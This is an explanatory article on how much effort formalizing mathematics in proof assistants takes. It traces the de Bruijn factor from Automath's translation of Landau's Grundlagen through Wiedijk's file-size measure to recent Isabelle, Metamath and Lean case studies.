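# The cost of formalizing mathematics and the de Bruijn factor

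## What does it take to turn an ordinary proof into one a computer can check?

Formalizing a mathematical text means translating it into a language in which a computer can check every step. Harrison (2008) defines a formal proof as one written in an artificial language that allows only a fixed set of steps, so that checking it is purely mechanical. Mathematicians write and check such proofs in a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Mizar. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed the first checker for general mathematics, Automath, in 1968. A formal proof has usually been several times as long as the proof it translates, and has taken far longer to write. The ratio of the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor. AI systems now do a good deal of the writing, which changes how much work a formal proof takes and who can produce one.

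### What an ordinary proof leaves out

Mathematicians write proofs for one another and skip whatever a trained reader can supply. *Formal Proof* (Hales, 2008) notes that ordinary proofs skip routine logical steps, assume an enormous amount of context, and appeal to intuition, especially in geometry and topology. A textbook may show that a graph is planar by drawing it, but the formal version needs an argument in place of the picture. Even Euclid's first proposition, which builds an equilateral triangle from two circles that each pass through the other's centre, assumes without proof that the circles meet.

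The mathematician Saunders Mac Lane wrote in 1986 that a proof in practice is a sketch, detailed enough to make its translation into a formal proof routine (quoted in Hamami 2019, *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*). The cost of formalization in effect tests whether that translation is routine. Bourbaki, the group of French mathematicians who rebuilt much of mathematics on set theory, thought that writing formal mathematics out in full was "absolutely unrealizable". They had a point about their own system, in which writing the number 1 would take more than 4 trillion primitive symbols, according to a calculation Hales reports.

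A person or an AI system using a proof assistant writes a proof script, a much shorter text than the complete proof, and the program builds the rest from it. Scripts consist largely of tactics, commands that each move the proof forward. Some tactics do one small thing, such as applying a named theorem. Others search for an argument. In Lean, `linarith` handles linear equations and inequalities, and `simp` simplifies expressions using a stock of known identities. This automation mostly fills gaps that a mathematician would not have noticed. If a step has no proof yet, the author can write the placeholder `sorry`. Lean then prints a warning and continues checking, so the author can outline an argument long before filling in the details.

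The tactics produce a complete proof in a small core language. The kernel, a small program inside the proof assistant, then checks that proof. The Rocq manual explains that users have to trust only the kernel, and that a buggy tactic does no harm because the kernel checks its output. The same is true of a script that an AI system wrote by trial and error. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, Lean's kernel is small enough for outside developers to write their own and check Lean proofs independently.

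Formalization would still be impractical if every proof had to start from the axioms. Instead, a new proof can cite definitions and theorems from a library that earlier users have formalized. Lean's main library is Mathlib, which volunteers began in 2017. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* lists 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems from 588 contributors. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) puts it at over two million lines, covering most of an undergraduate degree, a substantial part of graduate school and some research topics. The other systems have large libraries too. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.7 million lines for Mizar's library and 4.8 million for Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, though about half the articles in the Isabelle archive concern algorithms.

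Mathlib also shows how much longer a complete proof is than the script that produces it. The Lean Kernel Arena, a site that compares proof checkers, exports the whole library in the form that kernels read. Its *Test "mathlib"* page lists the export at 112.1 million lines and 5.9 gigabytes. That is roughly fifty times as many lines as the scripts, though the ratio is only an indication because the two formats count lines differently. Lean's official kernel checks the file in 33.7 minutes, and about two dozen other checkers, some of them variants of one another, also accept it. Hundreds of people spent years writing the library, so checking takes very little time by comparison, and nearly all the effort goes into producing the script.

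Until recently, people translated proofs into a form a computer can check by hand. When an AI system does the translation, it is called autoformalization. Taylor uses that word only when a language model writes the Lean code with little human input, and uses "semi-autoformalization" when a person guides the definitions and statements.

### The square root of 2

The standard small example is the theorem that √2 is irrational. Freek Wiedijk, a computer scientist in Nijmegen, used it to compare proof assistants. He let each contributor choose which proof to formalize, and he quoted the one in Hardy and Wright's number theory textbook to show how the argument is written for human readers. That proof takes three sentences. If √2 is rational, then a² = 2b² for some integers a and b with no common factor. So a² is even, and therefore a is even. Writing a = 2c gives 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c² and b is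 even too, which contradicts the assumption that a and b have no common factor.

A computer can't check this text as it stands, partly because the text lacks detail, as Wiedijk explains in *The Seventeen Provers of the World*. One way to see how much is missing is to write the same steps in the grammar of a proof assistant and count the errors it reports. Wiedijk did this for Mizar in *Ten Formal Proof Sketches*. His sketch follows Hardy and Wright almost phrase by phrase, and Mizar reports errors on eight of its 14 lines. The version that Mizar accepts has 31 lines, which the table sorts by the textbook step they serve.

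| Textbook step | Lines in Mizar | Where the extra lines come from |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose √2 is rational | 3 | Nothing extra: the statement, the word "proof" and the assumption |
| a² = 2b², with no common factor | 9 | Unpacking "rational" into b ≠ 0, √2 = a/b and no common factor; showing b² ≠ 0; squaring the fraction; clearing the denominator |
| a² is even, so a is even | 3 | Citing the definition of "even" and a library theorem about even squares |
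| a = 2c | 2 | Citing the definition of "even" again |
| 4c² = 2b², so 2c² = b² | 6 | Rewriting 4 as 2·2 and as 2², regrouping a product, cancelling a 2 |
| b is even | 2 | Stating that b² is even, which the textbook skips |
| Contradiction | 5 | 2 divides both numbers, so it divides their greatest common divisor, which is 1 |
| End of proof | 1 | Closing keyword |

None of the extra lines adds an idea. The condition b² ≠ 0 appears because the next step needs a nonzero denominator, but no human reader would ask for it. Nineteen of the 31 lines include a justification, and sixteen of those cite a library item by its number, so whoever wrote the proof had to find each item first. Finding the right lemma takes time but adds very little to the length of the text.

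Better automation shortens the formal proof. The blog post *My First Lean 4 Proof the Irrationality of Sqrt 2* (2026), whose author worked with the AI coding tool Claude Code, gives a 12-line Lean proof, not counting imports. Three of those lines correspond to the six lines of Mizar algebra. In them, `ring_nf` first expands (2k)² into 4k², because `linarith` does not multiply out squares, and `linarith` then does the rest. When the author deleted the step showing that the second number is even, Lean rejected the file and identified the missing fact.

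The Lean proof is also shorter because it proves less. It proves that no two natural numbers m and n without a common factor satisfy 2m² = n², and it mentions neither √2 nor the word "irrational". Anyone who wants the usual theorem in Lean can cite `irrational_sqrt_two`, which is already in Mathlib, in one line. So the same piece of mathematics takes 31 lines, 12 lines or one, depending on the automation, the library and exactly what the author chose to state.

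### Four kinds of work

The example involves most of the work needed to formalize something larger: stating the theorem and its definitions, building missing library material, filling in steps, and maintaining the result. Better tools affect these tasks differently, so it helps to estimate the effort for each separately.

Just stating the theorem often takes work. Lean treats natural numbers, integers, rationals and reals as separate types, and *Number Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Mathematics in Lean*, calls moving between them "a headache". The Lean project *Irrationality of √2* therefore defines separate statements for real and natural numbers, and proves a further theorem to get from one to the other. The official Isabelle proof, by Makarius and Nipkow in *Theory Sqrt*, starts with a statement about real numbers, and its first several lines reduce this to one about whole numbers.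 For deeper theorems, the definitions are longer than the statement. The four colour theorem takes two short lines to state in Georges Gonthier's Rocq formalization, but Wiedijk prints seven definitions to give an impression of what those lines mean (what counts as a map, a region, a colouring), and these depend on others that he leaves out.

Formalizing a proof often requires material that the system's library lacks. Wiedijk asked specialists in 17 systems for a proof that √2 is irrational, and most of the formalizations needed a few lemmas that belonged in the system's standard library. Some systems had no real numbers, so their users proved only the corresponding fact about whole numbers. In a large project, a gap like this can lead to a different proof. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, describes how a team formalizing Maryna Viazovska's theorem on sphere packing found a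 more direct argument for one part of the published proof, which relied on technical results that would have taken a long time to formalize.

The table above shows the work of filling in steps, which grows when the same object belongs to several structures at once. In the textbook proof of Lagrange's theorem, a basic result about finite groups, ag₁ = bg₂ leads to g₁g₂⁻¹ = a⁻¹b in one step. Wiedijk's Mizar proof takes nine equalities, and the first two only reinterpret elements of the subgroup as elements of the larger group. Automation helps most with this kind of work, and a language model that can guess lemma names and retry after an error message should help too.

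A finished formal proof still needs maintenance, because the libraries it depends on keep changing. Baanen and colleagues, who help to run Mathlib, warn that code written for one version may not compile with a later one. Most breakages are simple renamings, and Mathlib keeps the old names working for several months, with a warning. Other breakages are harder to foresee. For example, a script may call `simp` and then a command that expects the result to have an exact form. If a new simplification rule in the library makes `simp` go further than before, the next command fails, although the mathematics has not changed. Mathlib now runs a program that flags this pattern. Occasionally the whole library has to be converted at once. In 2023, volunteers and Lean's developers finished porting Mathlib, by then over a million lines, from Lean 3 to the incompatible Lean 4. If a project stops keeping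 up with such changes, its results may never get into the shared library, and later projects then cannot easily build on them.

People do this work because a reader who cannot follow a proof can rely on the computer's check instead, provided someone has confirmed that the formal statement says what the theorem is supposed to say. Lee's examples are proofs that even experts found hard to vouch for, including Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which relies on computer calculations that nobody could verify by hand. Machine-written mathematics puts many more readers in that position, so researchers propose using formal proof to oversee AI systems whose arguments people cannot easily judge. The Lean reference manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious code and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. A trusted party writes the statement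 with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the AI system submits a file that fills it in. The tool then confirms that the statement and all its definitions are unchanged, that the proof uses no forbidden axioms, and that every kernel in use accepts it.

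## What is the de Bruijn factor, and how is it measured?

The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of formal to informal length. Wiedijk gave it its usual definition in 2000, but the idea came from de Bruijn's Automath project in Eindhoven, whose members formalized a whole mathematics book.

### De Bruijn's loss factor

Each line of an Automath text introduces a variable, assumption, axiom or basic notion, or defines a new name in terms of older ones. Proofs also get names, so a later line can apply a theorem by writing its name, followed by the objects it concerns and the names of the proofs that its conditions hold. Automath has no tactics that search for an argument, but its checker unfolds definitions to determine whether two expressions agree, which saves a lot of writing. According to *A Survey of the Project Automath* (de Bruijn, 1980), texts that spelled out every application of the language's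 rules would be hundreds of times longer.

Translating a text into Automath made it longer. De Bruijn called the ratio the loss factor and put it at "something like 10 or 20" for very meticulous ordinary mathematics. He cared more that the factor "does not increase if we go further in the book". If that is right, the length of a formalization is proportional to the length of the book. If the factor instead rose by a tenth with every chapter, the thirtieth chapter would need about sixteen times as much formal text per page as the first. Definitions can keep the factor constant, because later lines can use a short name for something that took pages to construct. Without such names, Bourbaki's expression for the number 1 takes trillions of symbols.

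De Bruijn recognized that the factor varies from text to text. He found condensed, abstract mathematics the easiest to translate, and proofs that various forms of the axiom of choice are equivalent hardly grew. Analysis and combinatorics were harder because mathematicians in those fields rely on experience that they never write down.

The main evidence that the factor is constant was one translation. In 1968 de Bruijn's group decided to test the language on Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, a textbook that starts from Peano's axioms for the natural numbers and constructs the fractions, the real numbers and finally the complex numbers. L. S. van Benthem Jutting wrote the translation, which has 13,433 lines. The final run, in October 1975, took 42 minutes to verify it. That checker turned out to have two flaws, so a new program checked the book again in 1977. Paulson (2021), in *NG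 de Bruijn and AUTOMATH*, calls the translation a landmark and traces the idea of the de Bruijn factor to it. *Verified Representations of Landau's "Grundlagen" in the lambda-delta Family* describes the translation as the only non-trivial development that anyone finished in an Automath language.

Van Benthem Jutting's *Checking Landau's "Grundlagen" in the Automath System* (1979) compares the lengths of Landau's German text and its formalization chapter by chapter. In the formalization, he counted stored expressions, including every expression inside a larger one. For the German text, he estimated the number of words, treating "x" and "+" as words.

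| Chapter | Expressions | German words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Natural numbers | 12,200 | 3,200 | 3.8 |
| 2. Fractions | 25,800 | 4,900 | 5.3 |
| 3. Cuts (positive real numbers) | 30,300 | 5,300 | 5.7 |
| 4. Real numbers | 35,000 | 5,500 | 6.4 |
| 5. Complex numbers | 60,500 | 11,000 | 5.5 |

He thought the 6.4 might come from complicated definitions by cases. Landau defines the sum of two real numbers separately for different combinations of signs and sizes, and that one definition took about 180 lines of Automath. Chapter 1 may have come out low because it contains no calculations.

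The ratio rises for four chapters and then falls, so it does not keep growing, but it varies by two-thirds, so "constant" describes it only loosely. The choice of book also made a constant ratio more likely. De Bruijn's group picked Landau partly for his even style, in which the steps do not get bigger towards the end. In a textbook whose steps do get bigger, each later line would stand for more formal reasoning, and the factor would presumably rise.

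Some of the extra length came from the language rather than the mathematics. To derive "A and B" from a proof p of A and a proof q of B, the writer had to supply A, B, p and q, although the machine could have worked out A and B from p and q. An extension called AUT-SYNT let writers leave such items out, but it had no checking program until after van Benthem Jutting had finished. De Bruijn expected this kind of "efficient abbreviation" to lower the factor.

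The de Bruijn factor also depends on which proof is translated. Landau's Satz 27 states that every nonempty set of natural numbers has a least element. Van Benthem Jutting thought the printed proof was badly organized, but he translated it anyway and then wrote a more direct one. The direct proof is 17% shorter in German (116 words instead of 139) and 42% shorter in Automath (264 occurrences of names instead of 458). De Bruijn admitted that tidying up the whole book first would have made the translation much easier, but he wanted to show that Automath could handle mathematics as people write it.

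### Wiedijk's definition

Counting expressions and words suits one system and one patient author. Wiedijk, in *The De Bruijn Factor*, a note he presented as a poster in 2000, used file sizes instead, which anyone can measure for any pair of texts. The informal text has to be in TeX, the typesetting language that most mathematicians use. There are two versions of the ratio:

apparent factor = size of the formal file ÷ size of the TeX file

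intrinsic factor = size of the compressed formal file ÷ size of the compressed TeX file

For the intrinsic factor, Wiedijk compresses both files with gzip because raw file size depends on details with no mathematical content. Indentation takes eight times as many characters in spaces as in tabs. The TeX command for the symbol ⇔ has 15 characters, while the notation in a proof assistant may be `<=>`. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short reference to its earlier occurrence and gives frequent characters shorter codes. A long variable name therefore adds its full length to the raw file at every use, but only its first use adds much to the compressed file.

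Compression also shrinks repetition that does have content. If a formal proof treats six cases in nearly identical lines, gzip stores little beyond the first case, though someone had to write all six. So the intrinsic factor comes closer to measuring how much new information the formal text contains than how much its author typed.

For Landau's book, the TeX file is 189 kilobytes and the Automath file is 736 kilobytes, which gives an apparent factor of 736/189 = 3.9. After compression, the files are 42 and 155 kilobytes, so the intrinsic factor is 155/42 = 3.7.

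Part of the proof of Satz 27 shows where the extra text comes from. Landau takes a nonempty set N and collects in M all numbers less than or equal to every element of N. He then needs to show that M does not contain every number. He does it in one sentence: for each y in N, y + 1 is not in M, because y + 1 > y. The Automath version takes six steps:

1. An earlier theorem gives y + 1 > y.
2. So y + 1 ≤ y is false.
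3. So it is false that y being in N implies y + 1 ≤ y.
4. So y + 1 is not a lower bound of N.
5. This contradicts the assumption that every number is a lower bound of N.
6. N has at least one element, so the assumption fails.

Wiedijk's other two cases used Mizar, a more powerful and more readable system. One was a section of a paper on filtering black-and-white images, which grew from 7.7 to 35.3 kilobytes, or from 2.6 to 8.0 compressed, for an apparent factor of 4.6 and an intrinsic factor of 3.1. The other was four pages of a handbook on continuous lattices, a kind of ordered structure. These grew from 11.7 to 78.4 kilobytes, or from 4.0 to 16.3 compressed, for factors of 6.7 and 4.1. Wiedijk suspected that the paper's looser writing had cancelled out Mizar's advantages, since it leaves several facts unproved with only the remark that they "are easily derived". He attributed the handbook's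 higher factors to its higher level of reasoning.

Wiedijk remarks that formal and informal texts compress about equally well, so the apparent and intrinsic factors are about the same. This holds for Landau's book, where compression leaves 21% of the Automath file and 22% of the TeX. In the Mizar cases, it leaves 21 to 23% of the formal files but 34% of the TeX, so the apparent factor is about one and a half times the intrinsic one. This is probably because these TeX files are very short, which gives gzip little earlier text to refer back to. If so, intrinsic factors for a page or two of mathematics tend to be too low.

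Neither ratio can be calculated without an informal text to divide by, so a proof written directly in a proof assistant has no de Bruijn factor. Jeffery Zucker's *Real Analysis*, a long manuscript that he wrote directly in an Automath language, is one example.

The formalizer also has to decide what counts as part of the translation. Van Benthem Jutting had to set up some logic before chapter 1 that none of Landau's chapters covers, and he left it out. Including it would have added about 6%. Mario Carneiro, a Lean developer, similarly advised in the Zulip Chat Archive (2020) that supporting library material should generally count only if the informal text contains it too. This makes the comparison of texts fair, but when the library has large gaps, the factor leaves out much of the work of formalization.

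### How Automath can have a factor of 20 and of 3.7

De Bruijn's figure of 10 or 20 is roughly three to five times the factor Wiedijk measured for Automath's largest finished text. De Bruijn did not say which units he had in mind, and the choice of units makes a big difference to the factor.

| Formal side | Informal side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed Automath file, 155K | Compressed TeX file, 42K | 3.7 |
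| Automath file, 736K | TeX file, 189K | 3.9 |
| Stored expressions in the five chapters, 163,800 | Estimated German words, 29,900 | 5.5 |
| Coded text in the checker's memory, 6,500K | TeX file, 189K | 34 |

The last row divides van Benthem Jutting's figure for memory by the size of Wiedijk's TeX file. The result is somewhat high because the coded text includes the preliminary logic and a second version of chapter 4. The checker needed about 30 bytes for each expression, mostly for references to the expression's parts. De Bruijn guessed that the coded text was 10 to 50 times as large as a direct encoding of Landau's words and symbols. His loss factor overlaps that range, so he may have been thinking of what the machine stored.

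He may also have been giving a cautious round number for all the group's experiments, some of which used AUT-68, an older version of the language in which the basic logic took considerably more text. Either way, the first three ratios in the table are well below 10. Wiedijk's is the most useful for estimating effort, because it concerns the text a person has to write.

### Why so many factors are close to four

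Wiedijk kept collecting cases on a web page, *The "de Bruijn factor"*, which he last changed in 2012. The page adds six texts to the original three. In the table, HOL stands for a family of proof assistants based on higher-order logic, and all the factors are intrinsic.

| Informal text | Length | System | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nathanson, *Additive Number Theory* | 1 page | HOL | 0.44 |
| A proof that the multiset order is well-founded | 1 page | Isabelle | 1.1 |
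| The same proof | 1 page | HOL | 1.3 |
| Knopp, *Theory and Application of Infinite Series* | 3 pages | HOL | 3.7 |
| Engelking, *General Topology* | 1 page | HOL | 3.7 |
| Cohen, *Computability and Logic* | 4 pages | HOL | 4.1 |
| Whyburn, *Topological Analysis* | 1 page | HOL | 8.8 |

With the earlier three, that makes ten measurements, six of which are between 3.1 and 4.1. Wiedijk thinks the factor ends up around four because people generally choose texts whose difficulty suits their system. Someone with a basic system picks a detailed book like Landau's, and someone with a better one tries a handbook for specialists. That would explain why Automath in 1975 and Mizar in the 1990s have nearly the same factor, although Mizar users can leave out more.

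That guess is plausible, but these figures can't confirm it, because nearly every text appears with only one system. In 2000 Wiedijk imagined a benchmark in which people would formalize the same texts in different proof assistants, but decided that the technology was not ready. The only direct comparison on his list is the multiset proof, where the two systems differ by less than a fifth. The HOL entries alone vary twentyfold, from 0.44 to 8.8. In this small sample, the choice of text matters much more than the choice of system.

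Landau's book shows how much the de Bruijn factor depends on how concisely the informal text is written. The book takes 173 pages to build the arithmetic of complex numbers from logic, and Džamonja, Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2021), in *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL*, reckon that the material would fit into a tenth of the space. If Landau had written that shorter book, the same Automath file would have an apparent factor of nearly 40. Džamonja et al. call the de Bruijn factor "highly inexact", and a terse proof they formalized had a factor of 20 or more by a crude count of lines.

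### The de Bruijn threshold

Wiedijk ended his note of 2000 by conjecturing that each kind of mathematics probably has a value of the factor below which people will start using proof checkers for serious work, such as verifying their own results and communicating the exact details to others. He called this value the de Bruijn threshold and gave no number for it. He only hoped that it was not below one, since he thought a formalization could probably never be as short as the original. The 0.44 on his later list is an exception, at least by compressed size and for a single page.

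The conjecture assumes that mathematicians avoided proof assistants because formal proofs were too long or took too much work. This assumption has some support. *Univalent Foundations and the UniMath Library* (Bordg, 2017) reports that mathematicians have criticized formalization as tedious, and quotes de Bruijn's remarks about the loss factor. But length is only a rough measure of work, as the search for library theorems in the √2 example showed.

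Many mathematicians may also have seen little to gain. De Bruijn wrote that most of them can check very well what they read and write, and that they also trust results they know others have checked. He thought that very little of the literature was flawless, but he called meticulous checking "definitely unpopular". He thought formal checking might be important for hard, condensed arguments with little intuition behind them, and for very long chains of elementary steps. A mathematician with such a proof might accept a factor of ten, while the author of a short, clear proof might not bother even at a factor of one. A threshold would then depend on how much a mathematician doubts the proof, as well as on the kind of mathematics.

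Learning the language seems to have been a smaller obstacle. De Bruijn reported that within two or three weeks, mathematics students with no training in logic could learn AUT-QE, the version of Automath used for Landau's book, and get a piece of their own text through the checker.

If Wiedijk is right about why factors cluster around four, it will also be hard to tell when a field crosses its threshold, because people who get better tools will move on to harder texts and the factors they publish will stay about the same. To measure how much the tools have improved, someone would have to formalize the same pages again with each new generation of proof assistants.

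## Why do measured factors differ so much, and do they grow with depth?

Factors published by people other than Wiedijk and van Benthem Jutting run from just under 1 to about 25. Many come from Isabelle projects at Cambridge. Koutsoukou-Argyraki, Li and Paulson (2021), in *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL*, formalized results from three research papers on when the sum of an infinite series is irrational or transcendental. Džamonja and colleagues formalized a theorem of Nash-Williams and a seven-page proof by Jean Larson, both in infinite combinatorics. Paulson (2021), in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle*, formalized both incompleteness theorems. The lowest factor comes from Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2026), in *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL*.

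There are fewer figures for other systems. Carneiro (2016), in *Formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem*, used Metamath, a system with a very simple checker, and compared his factors with those of older proofs in HOL Light and Isabelle. Dirichlet's theorem concerns primes in arithmetic progressions, and the prime number theorem approximates the number of primes below x. Caminati (2012), in *A simplified framework for first-order languages and its formalization in Mizar*, formalized first-order logic as far as Gödel's completeness theorem and the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. For Lean, Buzzard, Carneiro and colleagues (2020), in *de Bruijn factor of Lean*, discussed how to measure a factor, and one of them tried it on the sensitivity theorem, a result about Boolean functions.

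| Informal text | System | Unit | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union-closed conjecture, special case | Isabelle | Compressed plain text | Just under 1 |
| Textbook on first-order logic, 80 pages | Mizar | Compressed bytes | 3.3 (5.4 uncompressed) |
| Dirichlet's theorem | HOL Light | Compressed bytes | 4.7 |
| Prime number theorem | Isabelle | Compressed bytes, partly estimated | 4.8 |
| Sensitivity theorem | Lean | Compressed bytes | 5.1 |
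| Prime number theorem | Metamath | Compressed bytes, partly estimated | 7.7 |
| Dirichlet's theorem | Metamath | Compressed bytes, partly estimated | 19.9 |
| Gödel's first theorem, core of the proof | Isabelle | Lines | 8.4 |
| Both of Gödel's theorems | Isabelle | Lines | 12 |
| Transcendence criteria (Hančl and Rucki) | Isabelle | Lines | 13 |
| Nash-Williams theorem | Isabelle | Lines | 20 or more |
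| Irrationality criteria (Hančl) | Isabelle | Lines | 21 |
| Larson's proof | Isabelle | Lines | 23 |
| Irrationality criteria (Erdős and Straus) | Isabelle | Lines | 25 |

All the factors measured by line count are above 8, and all but one of those measured by compressed file size are below 8. Some of that gap arises because most of the line counts are for terse research papers, but a good part of it comes from the unit of measurement.

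### Lines and bytes

Carneiro's data can be used to compute the factor by both line count and compressed size. The Isabelle proof of the prime number theorem has 19,713 lines and corresponds to 37 textbook pages. At 35 lines a page, the rate Paulson uses for his Gödel source, its factor is about 15 by lines, compared with 4.8 by compressed size. Carneiro's Metamath proof has 5,100 lines, which gives a factor of about 4 by lines and 7.7 by compressed size. The Isabelle proof has almost four times as many lines as the Metamath proof but is nearly 40% smaller when compressed. On average, a line of the Isabelle proof compresses to about 5 bytes and a line of the Metamath proof to about 31.

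If the same conversion held for the irrationality and transcendence criteria, their factors of 25, 21 and 13 would fall to about 8, 7 and 4. It may not hold exactly, because the prime number theorem script dates from 2004 and Isabelle style has changed since. Still, the real difference between a line-based factor of 25 and a byte-based factor of 5 is probably much less than fivefold.

Even with a fixed unit, the factor depends on small decisions, such as whether to count comments and how much to polish the formal proof. The Lean file for the sensitivity theorem compresses to 5,931 bytes and the informal proof to 1,159, which gives the factor of 5.1. Without its comments, the Lean file compresses to 3,960 bytes, and the factor drops to 3.4. Paulson cut his proof of Gödel's theorems from 17,000 lines to 12,400 by polishing it and removing unused material. The first version would have had a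 factor of 16 instead of 12.

Sometimes the size of the informal text is only an estimate. Carneiro had no TeX source for his textbook, so he had to estimate its compressed size, and his estimate works out to 550 bytes a page. The four handbook pages that Wiedijk measured were about 1,000 bytes each. At 1,000 bytes a page, the two Metamath factors would be about 11 and 4.

### What the original text leaves out

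The clearest evidence about the effect of detail comes from the Nash-Williams project, where the system, the unit and the style of formal proof stay the same from one lemma to the next. The table compares the Isabelle proofs with the informal ones, which Džamonja and colleagues took from a book by Stevo Todorčević and an email he sent them.

| Informal proof | Isabelle lines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
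| One-line remark that a lemma follows by "a simple diagonalisation procedure" | 190 | 190 |
| Six-line sketch, sent by email | 167 | 28 |
| Four-line proof without details | 69 | 17 |
| Eleven-line proof of the main theorem, for two colours | 65 | 6 |

The main theorem has a shorter formal proof than several lemmas that the book treats as obvious. Larson's paper also has steps that are easy to see but slow to formalize. For example, she remarks that a certain pair of sequences "has form l" for some l, which a reader can see by imagining the two sequences cut up and interleaved. Turning that picture into a definition with provable properties took weeks.

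Textbooks usually spell out more than research papers, so they tend to produce lower factors. A formalizer who chooses the informal text can therefore change the factor a great deal. Caminati worked from his own paper, in which he covers only the new and less trivial points and takes the rest for granted. He thought it would make an unfair denominator, so he instead used 80 scanned pages of an undergraduate textbook that proves the same theorems from scratch, including the exercises and historical notes. His factor of 3.3 thus compares the formalization with a book that it does not follow line by line. Dividing by his own paper would have given a much larger number.

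Paulson formalized Gödel's theorems from an unusually careful source, but he still had to prove many facts it omits, such as that the numerical codes for formulas behave as intended. This is one reason the overall factor of 12 is higher than the factor of 8.4 for the core of the first theorem, where 80 informal lines became 671.

### How a library and automation can push the factor below 1

The union-closed conjecture is that if a finite family of finite sets contains the union of any two of its members, some element belongs to at least half the sets (leaving aside the family whose only member is the empty set). In 2021, Aaronson, Ellis and Leader proved it for the family of all sets A + R, where R is a fixed nonempty subset of a finite abelian group G, A is any subset of G, and A + R is the set of all sums of an element of A and an element of R. Their proof uses a bijection f from the family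 to itself such that |S| + |f(S)| is at least |G| for every set S in the family. The average size of the sets is therefore at least |G|/2, so some element of G lies in at least half of them.

The Isabelle version has 240 to 270 lines, depending on the count, and 100 of them prove the main theorem. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson give two reasons it is so short. They had built a library about sums of sets in 2022 for a different theorem, so they could cite basic facts about A + R just as the paper does. They also used Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes a goal to external automated provers and turns any proof they find into Isabelle text. A single automatic command proves one of the key identities from the definitions.

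The figure of "less than 1" is for the whole paper, though. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson compressed its full plain text, including the literature review and bibliography, but the proof itself fills only one page. Comparing the 100 lines of Isabelle with a page of about 35 lines gives a factor of roughly 3. However, 53 lines of the formalization prove the last step, from average size to the conjecture, which the paper leaves to the reader, and these lines raise the published figure. Even a factor of 3 is far below the other factors based on line counts in the table, which start at 8.4, so the library and the automation did make a large difference.

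Automation works best when a tool fits the subject. Erdős and Straus use, without stating it, the fact that 8B ln n + 1 < √n/4 for all large n, where B is a positive constant. The first Isabelle proof took about twenty lines. Manuel Eberl then finished `real_asymp`, a tactic for limits that proves it in one. The tactic does not handle the function that gives the nth prime, so Koutsoukou-Argyraki and colleagues still needed 28 lines to show that the ratio of consecutive primes tends to 1, and 56 lines for another estimate that Erdős and Straus assert without proof.

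A library only helps if people can find things in it. Caminati at first relied on a Mizar theorem about increasing sequences of sets. That theorem and its two supporting results took more than 250 lines. The people who wrote them had evidently missed a more general theorem already in Mizar's library, which made all three unnecessary.

The factor also depends on what the formalizer counts as library material, as with van Benthem Jutting's preliminary logic. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and colleagues wrote the theory of infinite products they needed and added it to Isabelle's standard library, so their count of 1,054 lines for that paper excludes it.

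### Stored proofs and fair comparisons

Carneiro's two Metamath factors describe complete proofs, in a format that already compresses them, while most of the others in the table describe scripts. Isabelle and HOL Light have to search for missing steps when they run a script, but Metamath's checker doesn't, because Metamath stores every step of a proof. Carneiro's proof of the prime number theorem takes 0.23 seconds to check, compared with an estimated half hour for the Isabelle version.

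For Dirichlet's theorem, the compressed Metamath proof is about nine times the size of the HOL Light script. Their de Bruijn factors, 19.9 and 4.7, differ only fourfold because Carneiro divided the Metamath size by that of ten textbook pages and the HOL Light size by that of a much shorter informal text. The ratio between these factors therefore has no clear meaning. The comparison is reasonable for the prime number theorem, where he used the same 37 pages for both Metamath and Isabelle, and the Metamath proof is only 1.6 times as large as the Isabelle one.

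Even formalizations of the same theorem are hard to compare. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem took Russell O'Connor 47,000 lines in Rocq, Natarajan Shankar 20,000 in the early prover Nqthm, Paulson 7,700 in Isabelle and John Harrison 4,400 in HOL Light. Paulson calls such comparisons "almost meaningless" because the four set up the theorem very differently. Shankar, for instance, wrote an interpreter for the programming language LISP inside the logic and used it to encode formulas. Some of the gap does come from the tools. O'Connor needed 1,900 lines to prove three facts about substituting terms for variables, while similar facts take two steps each with Isabelle's package for handling bound variables.

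So a comparison is informative when the informal text, the unit and the kind of formal object all match, as they do for the Nash-Williams lemmas and for the Lean file with and without its comments. Most pairs of rows in the big table differ in at least one of these, so they don't show that Mizar is more concise than Isabelle.

### Why names and lemmas keep proofs short

De Bruijn claimed that the factor stays constant as a book goes on. It might instead grow, because later notions are built from earlier ones. Suppose that each new notion in a theory mentions the previous one twice. If every notion has a name, 42 definitions take 42 lines, but without names the length doubles at every stage, and the last notion contains 2⁴² (about 4.4 trillion) copies of the first.

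Bourbaki's system is worse than this because of how it expresses "there exists". It has an operator τ that picks out an object with a given property, if there is one. To write that some x has the property R, one replaces every x in R with the expression τₓ(R), which itself contains a copy of R. If x occurs k times, the result is about k + 1 times as long as R, and nested quantifiers multiply the effect. Bourbaki define 1 using one-to-one correspondences between sets, so the definition contains several nested quantifiers. The figure of more than 4 trillion symbols comes from the logician Adrian Mathias, who calculated the exact length as 4,523,659,424,929. A later edition defines ordered pairs from sets instead of treating them as basic, and Robert Solovay calculated that this change alone lengthens the term for 1 to about 2.4 × 10⁵⁴ symbols.

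Definitions prevent this because a proof assistant unfolds a name only where a step requires it. Lemmas do the same for proofs. Without them, every use of a result would need its own copy of the proof, including copies of all the proofs inside it. Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov independently showed in 1979 that removing lemmas can lengthen a proof in first-order logic by a tower of exponentials. Ordinary mathematics also uses definitions and lemmas. A definition on page 10 saves space on page 200, and a formalizer who follows the original text saves space too, so the two texts can grow in proportion.

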